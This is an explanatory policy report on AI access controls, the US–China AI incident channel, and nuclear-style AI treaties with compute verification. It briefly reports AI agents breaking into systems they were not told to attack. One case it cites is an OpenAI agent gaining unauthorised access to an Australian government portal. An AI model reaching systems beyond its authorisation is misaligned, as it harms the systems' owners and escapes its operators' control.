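The order applied equally to rivals and to allies including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, despite those allies' intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington, as The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) notes. A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

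Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* collects blunter responses from national politicians. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said a nation dependent on others for its technology could be disconnected overnight. The British MP Al Carns said British companies had been testing the model and hospitals had been piloting it. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wrote that he wanted Fable 5 back and that the Netherlands should speed up work on its own models.

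European researchers saw the order as a warning but disagreed on how to respond. The Decoder quotes Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich, who called for joint European investment in models and chips on the scale of Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments built up together. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not develop models to compete with Fable 5. He suggested securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

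Röttger's approach would produce results sooner, but a contract with a developer would not be enough, because the June export order overrode the contracts Anthropic's customers already had. A European government would need a promise from the US government, preferably one that lasts longer than the nine months the United Arab Emirates got for G42.

Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, suggests that Europe could bargain for such a promise through a coalition of middle powers that each control part of the AI supply chain, such as the Netherlands with ASML's machines and South Korea with memory chips. She also wants Europe to raise its share of the world's AI compute from 5 to 20 per cent within five years, partly by hosting American firms in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. The coalition would have more leverage than any member alone, but carrying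 out its threats would hurt its own members. If it withheld Dutch machines to win access for Norway, the Dutch would bear most of the loss.

### Who gets the strongest models now

General access recovered quickly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, anyone with a suitable paid account can use Fable 5.2, the current public version. But developers now release their strongest cybersecurity models in stages, and foreign governments have had to negotiate access to them individually.

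| Recipient | What it can use | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Verified security teams | Recent Claude models, including Mythos, with fewer safeguards | Application to Anthropic, which can withdraw access |
| Members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme | GPT-6 Cyber | Application to OpenAI |
| European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Mythos 5 from September 2026, but not Mythos 5.1 | Negotiated with Anthropic |
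| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but not Mythos 5.1 | Voluntary cooperation with each developer |

Anthropic's programme for security teams has three tiers, which remove different safeguards. Independent researchers can apply for one tier, Defense Access, while organisations with certain kinds of account can apply for all three. Users must still follow Anthropic's general usage policy. Anthropic can enforce these conditions because the models run on servers that it or its cloud partners control.

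OpenAI uses a similar system. In September it released GPT-6 Astra to companies in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, before releasing it to ordinary customers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. On 5 November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a restricted model for finding and fixing software flaws. OpenAI trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to the company's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. This addresses a separate danger, that the model will attack systems its user never asked it to test.

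The developer formally decides who gets access, but the US government has considerable influence. In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the administration's request. Wingrove and Metz report that the government approved these partners, but OpenAI, in a statement quoted on Mondaq, said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. The difference matters to foreign companies because approval would give Washington a veto over their access.

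Anthropic's experience suggests that the government's influence outlasts the legal requirement. On 30 June, when it no longer needed a licence, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for Glasswing's international partners. It had just lost two products overnight, so it had good reason to consult the government first.

In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access, but the two sides argued over the type and scope of that access, and the June order complicated the talks. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after the proposal, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. The agency, which is meant to help protect Europe's hospitals and power grids, was therefore one version behind the approved American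 users.

Britain's AI Security Institute had tested earlier Anthropic models before release, but Anthropic left it out of the tests of Mythos 5.1 while giving access to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* attributes this to the Financial Times and says British officials feared a wider protectionist shift. Anthropic had not explained its decision, which may have had practical reasons. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, so there was evidently no general ban on sharing unreleased models with British testers.

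Whatever the reason, leaving out an experienced tester makes it more likely that a dangerous flaw goes unnoticed. It also seems at odds with Anthropic's stated aims. Soon after the release of Fable 5.1, Teresa Carlson, Anthropic's head of public sector work, said the company wanted the Five Eyes countries to have all its tools, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*. These countries, which share intelligence, are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Carlson's remark described a goal and gave their governments no right to early access.

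### What a developer loses when it publishes weights

The June order took effect within hours because every request to Fable 5 passed through computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Anthropic could stop the model, add a classifier and restart it with the new safeguard in place for every user. If Moonshot found a similar weakness in a model it had already published, it could release a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it.

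An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can copy and run offline. The developer cannot see who is using it or for what. Screening systems like Anthropic's classifiers are separate programs, so a user can leave them out. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can weaken the refusals with further training.

Large models still need substantial hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has just enough memory to hold the model. At the earlier estimate of $40,000 per installed chip, the server costs about $320,000, which most ministries and some criminal groups can afford. It has about 1 per cent of the computing power at which BIS's November limit on foreign data centres applies.

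Users who rent such a server are easier to control. A cloud company can check its customers and refuse to host a particular model, and a government can require it to do both. That would deter casual misuse, but a determined user could move to a provider in another country or buy the hardware.

Copyright licences can also impose conditions, which work best against large companies. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires the biggest commercial users to display the model's name. Meta's licences for its Llama models require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. A well-known company will probably comply because the developer could sue it and customers might notice a violation. Meta also prohibited military use, yet Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence.

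Unlike a buyer of chips or remote access, someone who has downloaded a model's weights needs nothing more from the developer. If the next version is also public, the developer cannot withhold that either. Safety conditions therefore have to be imposed before publication to be effective, and the developer's own government usually has the most power to impose them.

The United States recognised this limit in its former control on model weights, which covered only closed models. Reddie explains that open models were exempt because nobody could practically contain them after publication. Open weights are the purest case of non-interference in sharing, since a state receives the complete model without signing anything or being on good terms with its maker.

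### How far behind open weights are

Open-weight models are a useful alternative only if they are nearly as good as closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they trailed closed models by four months overall. In July the UK AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. If that range also applied to Mythos 5, open-weight models would match its June 2026 abilities between October 2026 and January 2027.

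That projection is rough. Two models are a small sample, and Mythos may have been an unusually large advance in hacking, which would take longer to match. Developers can also tune a model to do well on familiar tests, so the practical lag could be longer than the lag in scores. The figures compare only models that outsiders can use, and American developers may have stronger ones they have not released.

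The lag limits what staged access can achieve. If approved defenders get a model several months before its abilities become freely available, they can use that time to find and repair flaws in banks, hospitals and power grids. After that, attackers can have similar tools whatever conditions the original developer set. A European agency that spends three months negotiating access loses much of this head start, so excluding allies does harm even if the restrictions work as intended.

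Access conditions might lengthen the lag slightly. A developer can improve its own model by training it on a stronger model's answers. A closed supplier can make this harder by screening its customers, but it cannot prevent the practice completely without refusing so many customers that it damages its own business.

### Independence against recall

The main argument for open weights is that they protect a state from a decision like the one on 12 June. A Kenyan hospital that runs a Chinese model on its own server would have kept its access to the model during the American order, and would keep it if China changed its policy. The hospital can also adapt the model to Swahili without asking for permission. Even states that prefer American models benefit, because having a free alternative limits what an American supplier can demand of them.

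How much open-weight models limit a closed supplier's demands depends on the use. For translation or farming advice, a model four months behind is nearly as useful as the best, so the supplier has little leverage. For defending a national bank against attackers who may have the newest tools, a four-month lag could be decisive, and a government would probably accept strict terms for early access.

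Open weights give users only limited independence. Users still need chips, which mostly come from American companies, and their models may carry censorship or hidden flaws from training. According to The Decoder, Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that nobody should count on companies continuing to publish weights. A company that releases its best models for free may start charging for them when it needs money.

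Opponents of open weights argue that a release may harm people who had no part in the decision. If a model proves able to help someone make a pathogen, the developer cannot withdraw it, and the user's government may not know that anyone has it. Defenders of openness reply that outside researchers can examine published models more thoroughly and that criminals can often get the same help from a closed model. This reply is persuasive for abilities that are already widespread, but weak for a model that is the first to offer a dangerous ability, because nobody could undo a mistaken release.

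If Anthropic's tests of Kimi K2.7 are right, the abilities that alarmed American officials in June were already available from a Chinese developer, and switching off Fable 5 did almost nothing to contain them. But that would also mean that abilities serious enough to prompt an export order had spread before any government had a chance to stop them. A sensible policy would require a test for the few severe dangers before release and let developers publish most models freely. That test would not require buyers to change their laws, so it would preserve most of what non-interference offers them.

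China could impose such a test on its own developers. Its official policy has favoured open release, but the exception for sensitive technology in its 2025 Action Plan would let Beijing withhold a model it considered dangerous or strategically valuable. Export licensing gives it a legal way to do so. In 2020, while the United States was pressing for the sale of TikTok, China added content recommendation technology to its list of exports that need a licence, and it could probably add the weights of advanced models.

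Such a restriction would leave every existing copy in use, so it would not immediately harm countries that rely on Chinese models, but their models would fall further behind as American developers released new ones. After a year without new Chinese releases, a country that had been four months behind could be sixteen months behind, and American suppliers could then demand much more for access.

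## The United States–China dialogue on AI risk

Neither the United States nor China can easily dictate AI policy to the other, although China could stop publishing its models and the United States could again cut off foreign access to American ones. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022 without gaining any say in how Chinese developers test their models. China refines most of the world's rare earths, so it can retaliate if American pressure increases. In September 2026 the two governments agreed, without attaching conditions, to discuss AI risks and to warn each other about AI incidents.

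### How the trade negotiators took over

The Biden administration held AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement, and no second round followed. The idea came up again two years later at a summit in Beijing between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. According to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), both governments were worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI.

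Diplomats and science officials had shaped the Geneva round, but trade negotiators took charge this time. Fudan University attributed the change to convenience, since the trade teams already met often, and predicted that the AI talks would lean towards export controls. The first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it.

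### Two official texts

Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and each government published its own list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list.

| | White House | Chinese government |
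|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | A channel between the two governments for SI incidents | A channel between the two governments for AI incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both sides agreed to use it | Not mentioned |

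Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. China's Foreign Ministry was more careful, saying that China "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and it continued to write "artificial intelligence".

The difference is probably only one of wording, because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. But Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* reports that the fact sheet applies the term only to "applicable technologies". Researchers normally reserve the term for systems far more capable than people, so an American official who took it literally might not report a fault in an ordinary targeting program. A short list of examples would make clear which systems the term covers.

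The Chinese list puts the AI agreement seventh of eight items. Neither text mentions inspections, limits on development or any consequence for a government that stays silent about an incident. Each government can comply by attending meetings and answering the phone. The agreement is a form of non-interference between rivals, and its commitments are as shallow as any that WAICO asks of its members.

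Neither leader had wanted much more. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), while Xi spoke of keeping it under human control. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned afterwards that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Both sides also distrusted proposals to slow AI down. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media treated similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a ploy to help the United States. Neither side could be reassured without a way to check that the other was slowing down too.

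### When would a government use the channel?

AI agents have already broken into systems that nobody told them to attack. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing could reasonably have suspected espionage. A quick call from Washington might then have prevented a retaliatory attack.

Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident under the agreement, and that American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

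A government will therefore decide case by case. Let m be the chance that the other side mistakes an unexplained incident for an attack, H the harm its response would do, and E what a warning would cost in embarrassment and exposed secrets. If the other side always believes the warning, a government gives one when

m × H > E

Suppose, for illustration, that H is 100 and E is 3. If an escaped agent has a 10 per cent chance of being mistaken for an attack, a warning is worth 10 to the government, which is more than E, so the government gives the warning. If a developer discovers that its published model helps people make pathogens, the chance of this being mistaken for an attack might be 1 per cent. A warning is then worth only 1 to the government, so the government stays silent, although the danger to everyone else may be far greater.

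The channel should therefore work best for accidents that look hostile. It offers much less protection against dangers that mainly affect third countries, which have no right to a warning under either text.

The value of a warning also depends on whether the recipient believes it, because a state that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. If the recipient believes only one warning in five, the first call is worth 2 instead of 10, and the government may not make it. Regular contact between the officials who would make these calls could raise that proportion. China has declined such calls before, as in February 2023, when its defence minister would not speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

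### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and confirmed the direct channel for serious incidents.

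The exchange on testing goes beyond the September texts and could partly make up for China's absence from the network of safety institutes. But Bessent did not say that either country would require such tests, and he did not commit to slowing development. He said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and repeated that AI must stay under human control. The next day in Washington, Trump, who had resisted new rules, reversed course and announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiators would write them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers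 few results* (2026).

United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China–US AI dialogue takes the stage"), a Taiwanese newspaper report of 21 November, says the two sides had confirmed the officials' session for 27 November. The leaders met eight days before that session, so they could not announce any results from it. A written definition of an incident and a named contact on each side would be reasonable first results.

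### Human control of weapons, in 2024 and 2026

The most substantial claim about Shenzhen is that the leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent made it in a television interview with CNBC on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

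On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Use of nuclear weapons | Major military operations, by Bessent's account |
| What humans must do | Keep control of the decision | Be involved |
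| Form | In both governments' written accounts | Described by one official in an interview |
| Verification | None | None |

The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more, including a conventional missile strike or a naval blockade. But Bessent described its scope in two ways, first as "any military decisions" and then as major operations. Many armed forces already use automatic defences against incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a human to decide on each shot. The broader version could rule out these defences, so the narrower one is more plausible.

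"Involved" is also a weaker standard than "in control". An officer who approves two hundred computer-chosen targets in ten minutes is involved but has only three seconds to judge each one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He said the Chinese military wants AI partly to decide faster than its opponents. Both sides are therefore tempted to shorten human review, since a careful force may fear losing to a faster one.

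Neither country could easily catch the other breaking such a promise. Satellite photographs of a missile base don't show whether an officer read the computer's advice before approving it, and neither military will let its rival inspect its command software. The nuclear promise may hold anyway, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, but leaders have less interest in keeping decisions from machines in a fast naval battle.

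### Did the chip rule damage the talks?

The American rule on foreign data centres appeared three days before the Shenzhen meeting and took effect the day the leaders met. China's Foreign Ministry had already called it economic coercion and promised countermeasures. Beijing has broken off safety talks because of other disputes. In August 2022 it cancelled military maritime talks and suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

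This time the talks continued. Xi met Trump and asked for more cooperation on AI risk. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the two militaries held their maritime safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. China had interrupted the same arrangement in 2022. The AI session had been scheduled by 21 November.

This is fair evidence that a chip dispute need not stop safety talks, but it was an easy test. Taiwan matters more to Beijing than access to rented chips in Malaysia, and China has so few obligations under the AI dialogue that leaving would free it from almost nothing. China also had reason to stay calm because its trade truce with the United States runs only until 10 January 2027, and the leaders expected to discuss an extension in Miami in December. If the truce collapsed, the officials who run the AI dialogue would also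 have to manage the trade war.

It is unclear whether the leaders discussed chips. Beijing's account of the meeting mentioned neither chip controls nor the truce, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Trump said they had talked about AI, trade and oil. Bessent later said that Trump had taken a "very firm line" and that the H200 remained the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence. He may have meant a firm line with Xi or one within the administration.

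### Separate talks or a bargain?

The case for keeping safety talks separate from trade is that both countries lose if an AI accident leads to war, whichever is ahead in chips. Bessent made this argument about the military understanding, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". If either side could suspend the incident channel to punish a tariff, the channel would be least likely to work when relations were worst and the two governments needed it most. By this reasoning, it was a mistake to place the AI dialogue inside the trade consultations, even if it was convenient.

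Critics think talks on these terms mostly help China delay. Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University said the three summits of 2026 had served Xi's aim to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". China's trade record partly supports this view. China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026 but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. A promise about military software deserves less confidence than these trade promises because nobody can check it, while customs officers can count farm shipments.

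The Chinese economist Cui Fan told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage AI risks jointly while keeping its technological lead (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). That is a fair description of American policy in November 2026. The policy gives China a reason to doubt any American proposal that would slow Chinese developers, even one that would make the world safer.

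A bargain would have to offer China something for accepting checks, and chips are the obvious candidate. But Bessent said China was ordering few H200s because it wanted to build its own supply. In the earlier inequality, B is small for a chip that China hardly wants, so China would accept only light terms in return. It would accept stricter terms for better chips, but those would also strengthen the developers and the military that the controls are meant to hold back, and so reduce the lead that the United States regards as its main protection.

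The two approaches suit different problems. Warnings about accidents serve both governments' interests, so neither needs an incentive to share them, and they should be kept separate from trade disputes. A limit on what developers may build would require each side to give something up, and either side could gain by cheating, so it would need verification and probably concessions.

Testing falls between the two. American and Chinese testers could run the same tests on an open-weight model such as Kimi K2, as the network of safety institutes has done with others. Neither side would have to reveal an unreleased model or admit an inspector, and each could repeat the other's tests.

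## Nuclear safeguards and the AI treaties modelled on them

Nuclear diplomacy is the best-known example of states accepting limits and inspections in return for something they want. Since 1970 most of the world's governments have agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and admit inspectors, and in exchange they can buy civil nuclear technology. Several groups of researchers have proposed AI treaties based on this bargain, but inspectors do not yet have all the tools they would need.

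### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. Under the treaty, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, may keep their weapons but must negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire any. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members that have the technology agree to share equipment, materials and knowledge. In return, Article III requires the members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

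The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out these checks. Its inspectors compare a state's records with what they find on site, and use seals and cameras between visits. The system grew slowly. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the agency's first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The standard inspection agreement for NPT members followed in the early 1970s, thirteen years after the agency was founded.

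At first, exporters only had to make sure that inspectors could check what they sold. A country outside the treaty could run an inspected foreign reactor alongside an uninspected domestic one. Some early sales did not even require inspections. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied on a promise of peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

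In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group began to demand full-scope safeguards. A buyer that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state had to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, including those it had built itself. Inspectors had recently uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT member whose declared sites they had been visiting for years. For AI, the equivalent would be for a chip seller to demand access to every large data centre in the buyer's country, even those running on Chinese chips.

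The NPT has 190 members (Finke, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly does. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first weapon in 2006. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s, but inspections are not the only reason. Many members did not want a bomb, or relied on an American promise of protection, so they gave up little by complying.

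### The exception for India

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from full-scope safeguards, at the urging of the United States. India had not joined the NPT and had tested weapons again in 1998. In return, India agreed to place 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection and to continue its voluntary halt to testing. The other eight reactors and its weapons sites stayed closed to inspectors.

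Supporters could reasonably say that some inspection was better than none, since India was never going to accept the full terms. But the United States also wanted India as a partner against China, and reactor builders wanted the sales. Pakistan asked for a similar deal, and the United States refused. China then agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, claiming that an earlier agreement covered them.

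The exception therefore weakened the rule for other countries as well as India. Once a supplier waives a condition for a valued partner, its rivals have an excuse to do the same for theirs. The United Arab Emirates' exemption from American chip licences could give China a similar excuse if it ever has enough advanced chips to export.

### Three proposals for AI

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA, backed by a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which auditors could pause the development of a dangerous model. The strictest plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban large training runs. It comes from the Machine Intelligence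 Research Institute, an American group that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction. The plan uses "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense, not the White House's.

| | Belfield | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training runs of about 10^26 operations | Training runs above a set amount of compute | Training runs above 10^22 operations |
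| Limit | Risk assessment, security and tests; later perhaps prior approval | A pause if auditors find the risk unacceptable | Approval and monitoring up to 10^24 operations; a ban above that |
| What members receive | Advanced chips and a share of AI's benefits | Permission to train large models under oversight | Assurance that rivals have stopped; access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses |
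| Who inspects | National regulators and the new agency | A network of AI safety institutes | Coalition inspectors, plus American and Chinese intelligence |

Under Belfield's plan, each member would first require its developers to report a large training run in advance, show that the risks are acceptable and protect the model from theft. The agency would turn these national rules into a common standard, check that members apply it and help poorer members to use AI. Finally, members would stop selling large quantities of the best chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

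American chip rules already give the United States a way to enforce the Secure Chips Agreement, but they currently govern who uses the chips rather than how anyone trains a model. Belfield expected the UAE and Saudi Arabia to resent the agreement because neither had effective rules for frontier AI. In July 2026 the UAE got its chips without a licence and without having to adopt such rules. The United States would have to change what it requires of its chip customers before the agreement could work.

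Above their threshold, Scholefield and colleagues would require audits of the model, the developer's information security and the company's risk management. The risk management audit is modelled on nuclear practice. IAEA teams visit plants to read procedures and interview staff about their attitudes to safety, and auditors could do the same at an AI company. If the risks proved unacceptable, the safety institutes could order a pause, a power that the existing network of institutes lacks.

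The plan depends heavily on tests that are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score, and they quote the UK AI Security Institute's view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Many results will therefore be inconclusive, and the treaty would have to specify what happens then. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments must prove a model dangerous before they stop it, so development would continue after an inconclusive result. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted a treaty of their own, want the developer to prove the model safe, so development would stop. The choice of who must provide the proof could matter more than the compute threshold.

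Scher and colleagues' draft sets much stricter limits. They estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train its R1 model, four times what they would allow. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train a larger successor. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research into more efficient training methods, and inspectors would interview scientists to check that they had obeyed the ban.

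An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that no government currently wants their plan, and that it would give up useful technology and the American lead and risk exposing secrets. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify these losses and risks. A reader who accepts that estimate, and doubts that researchers can make superintelligence safe in time, should take the plan seriously. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand could reasonably prefer Belfield's lighter rules.

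The AI plans also differ from the NPT in what they offer members. An NPT member gives up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear power, so its reward is largely separate from the danger. Under Belfield's plan, members would receive chips, which could train a dangerous model if supervision failed. Scher and colleagues' plan avoids that problem because members would benefit mainly from each other's restraint, but a country with no frontier developers gains less from that than from a shipment of chips.

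### States that stay outside

Belfield's plan would cut outsiders off from the best chips, though they could regain access by complying. He expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, because of US-China rivalry and Western fears of espionage. The agency would then not inspect the second-largest AI power. Scholefield and colleagues also describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an organisation that certifies whole countries. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, so outsiders would lose customers as well as suppliers.

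Scher and colleagues go further because one determined outsider could defeat a ban. They estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would catch up within a couple of years. Their coalition would therefore start with export controls and sanctions, and could escalate to other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project.

Under the Nicaragua judgment, a refusal to sell chips would usually be lawful. But bombing a data centre in a country that never joined would violate the UN Charter unless the Security Council authorised it or the attackers could justify it as self-defence. A cyberattack that wrecked the site would probably be unlawful too. This plan would ultimately deny states the choice that conditional engagement gives them, which is to refuse and go without the benefit.

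### How would the limits end?

A government that agrees to stop training large models will want to know when it can start again. Finke thinks researchers have neglected this question, and he examines the exit terms of earlier agreements on weapons and the environment. None of them defines when it has succeeded and can end. Most cover only what happens when a member wants to leave early.

Members fear that the limits might outlast the danger, so that everyone forgoes better medicines or faster growth for no reason. They also fear that a rival might secretly prepare to leave, give notice and take the lead before others can react. A long notice period reduces the second fear but makes it harder for a member to leave a treaty that no longer makes sense.

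Finke recommends a five-year term for the treaty, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to relax the limits. The conditions for relaxing them would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider began building one.

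Under these terms, the limits lapse unless members agree to keep them. A country that expected to win a renewed race could refuse an extension, and its developers could spend the fifth year preparing to train. Scher and colleagues instead propose limits that would last by default until the danger had passed, perhaps for decades. They suggest conditions for lifting them, such as a years-long record of solving AI safety problems. One sceptical power on the Council might then be able to keep the limits in place indefinitely.

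Raising the compute limit in steps, as Finke suggests, would give members something at each step, so they would have less reason to leave. They could also stop raising the limit if a larger model proved dangerous.

Even a well-drafted exit clause cannot keep a determined state in a treaty. Under the NPT, a member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Many governments do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal, but it later tested nuclear weapons anyway. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

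The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a closer parallel to a compute limit, because it capped the tonnage of warships and the size of their guns. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934 and was free to build without the treaty's limits from the end of 1936. The two-year notice period gave other navies a clear warning, which was probably the most it could achieve.

A state might also join an AI treaty, receive chips for several years and then leave with them. American law requires most nuclear supply agreements to include a right to demand equipment back if the buyer ends its safeguards. A chip treaty could include the same right, or keep inspections in force for as long as the delivered chips remained useful. The exporters would still need the departing government's cooperation to recover the chips.

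### What inspectors can verify today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor or control AI hardware by how close each is to practical use. Its main finding is that the tools a treaty needs most are the least developed. The ratings are Ansari's own judgement of published work, so a company or intelligence agency may secretly be further ahead.

| Task | Method | Readiness in April 2026 |
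|---|---|---|
| Find a large data centre | Electricity use and heat | Available for rough detection |
| Check what is on a declared site | Physical inspection | Available |
| See how much compute a customer rents | Cloud billing records | Available, one provider at a time |
| Tell training from other work | Patterns of power and network use | Available if the operator cooperates |
| Confirm a chip's rough location | Timing its replies to known servers | Near term |
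| Follow chips from factory to disposal | An international registry | Near term |
| Count operations inside a chip | A tamper-resistant meter | Needs research and development |
| Prove how someone trained a model | Cryptographic training records | Needs research and development |
| Make a training run require several states' approval | Shared digital keys | Speculative |

The available tools have significant gaps. A power meter cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published its false-alarm rate. Software that classifies workloads has reached 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative tests, but researchers have not systematically tested it against an operator trying to hide a training run. A developer could also split the work. Ansari cites a RAND analysis showing that the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could in theory have appeared as 58 separate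 runs of 10^22 operations, each small enough to avoid monitoring under Scher and colleagues' draft.

Location checks are closer to use. A server sends a coded message to a chip and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is near the server. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years.

Visits to declared sites can work well with few inspectors. Belfield suggests checking random chips to see whether anyone has tampered with their monitoring features. If a fraction f of the chips are compromised and inspectors examine n of them, the chance of finding at least one is about

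1 − (1 − f)^n

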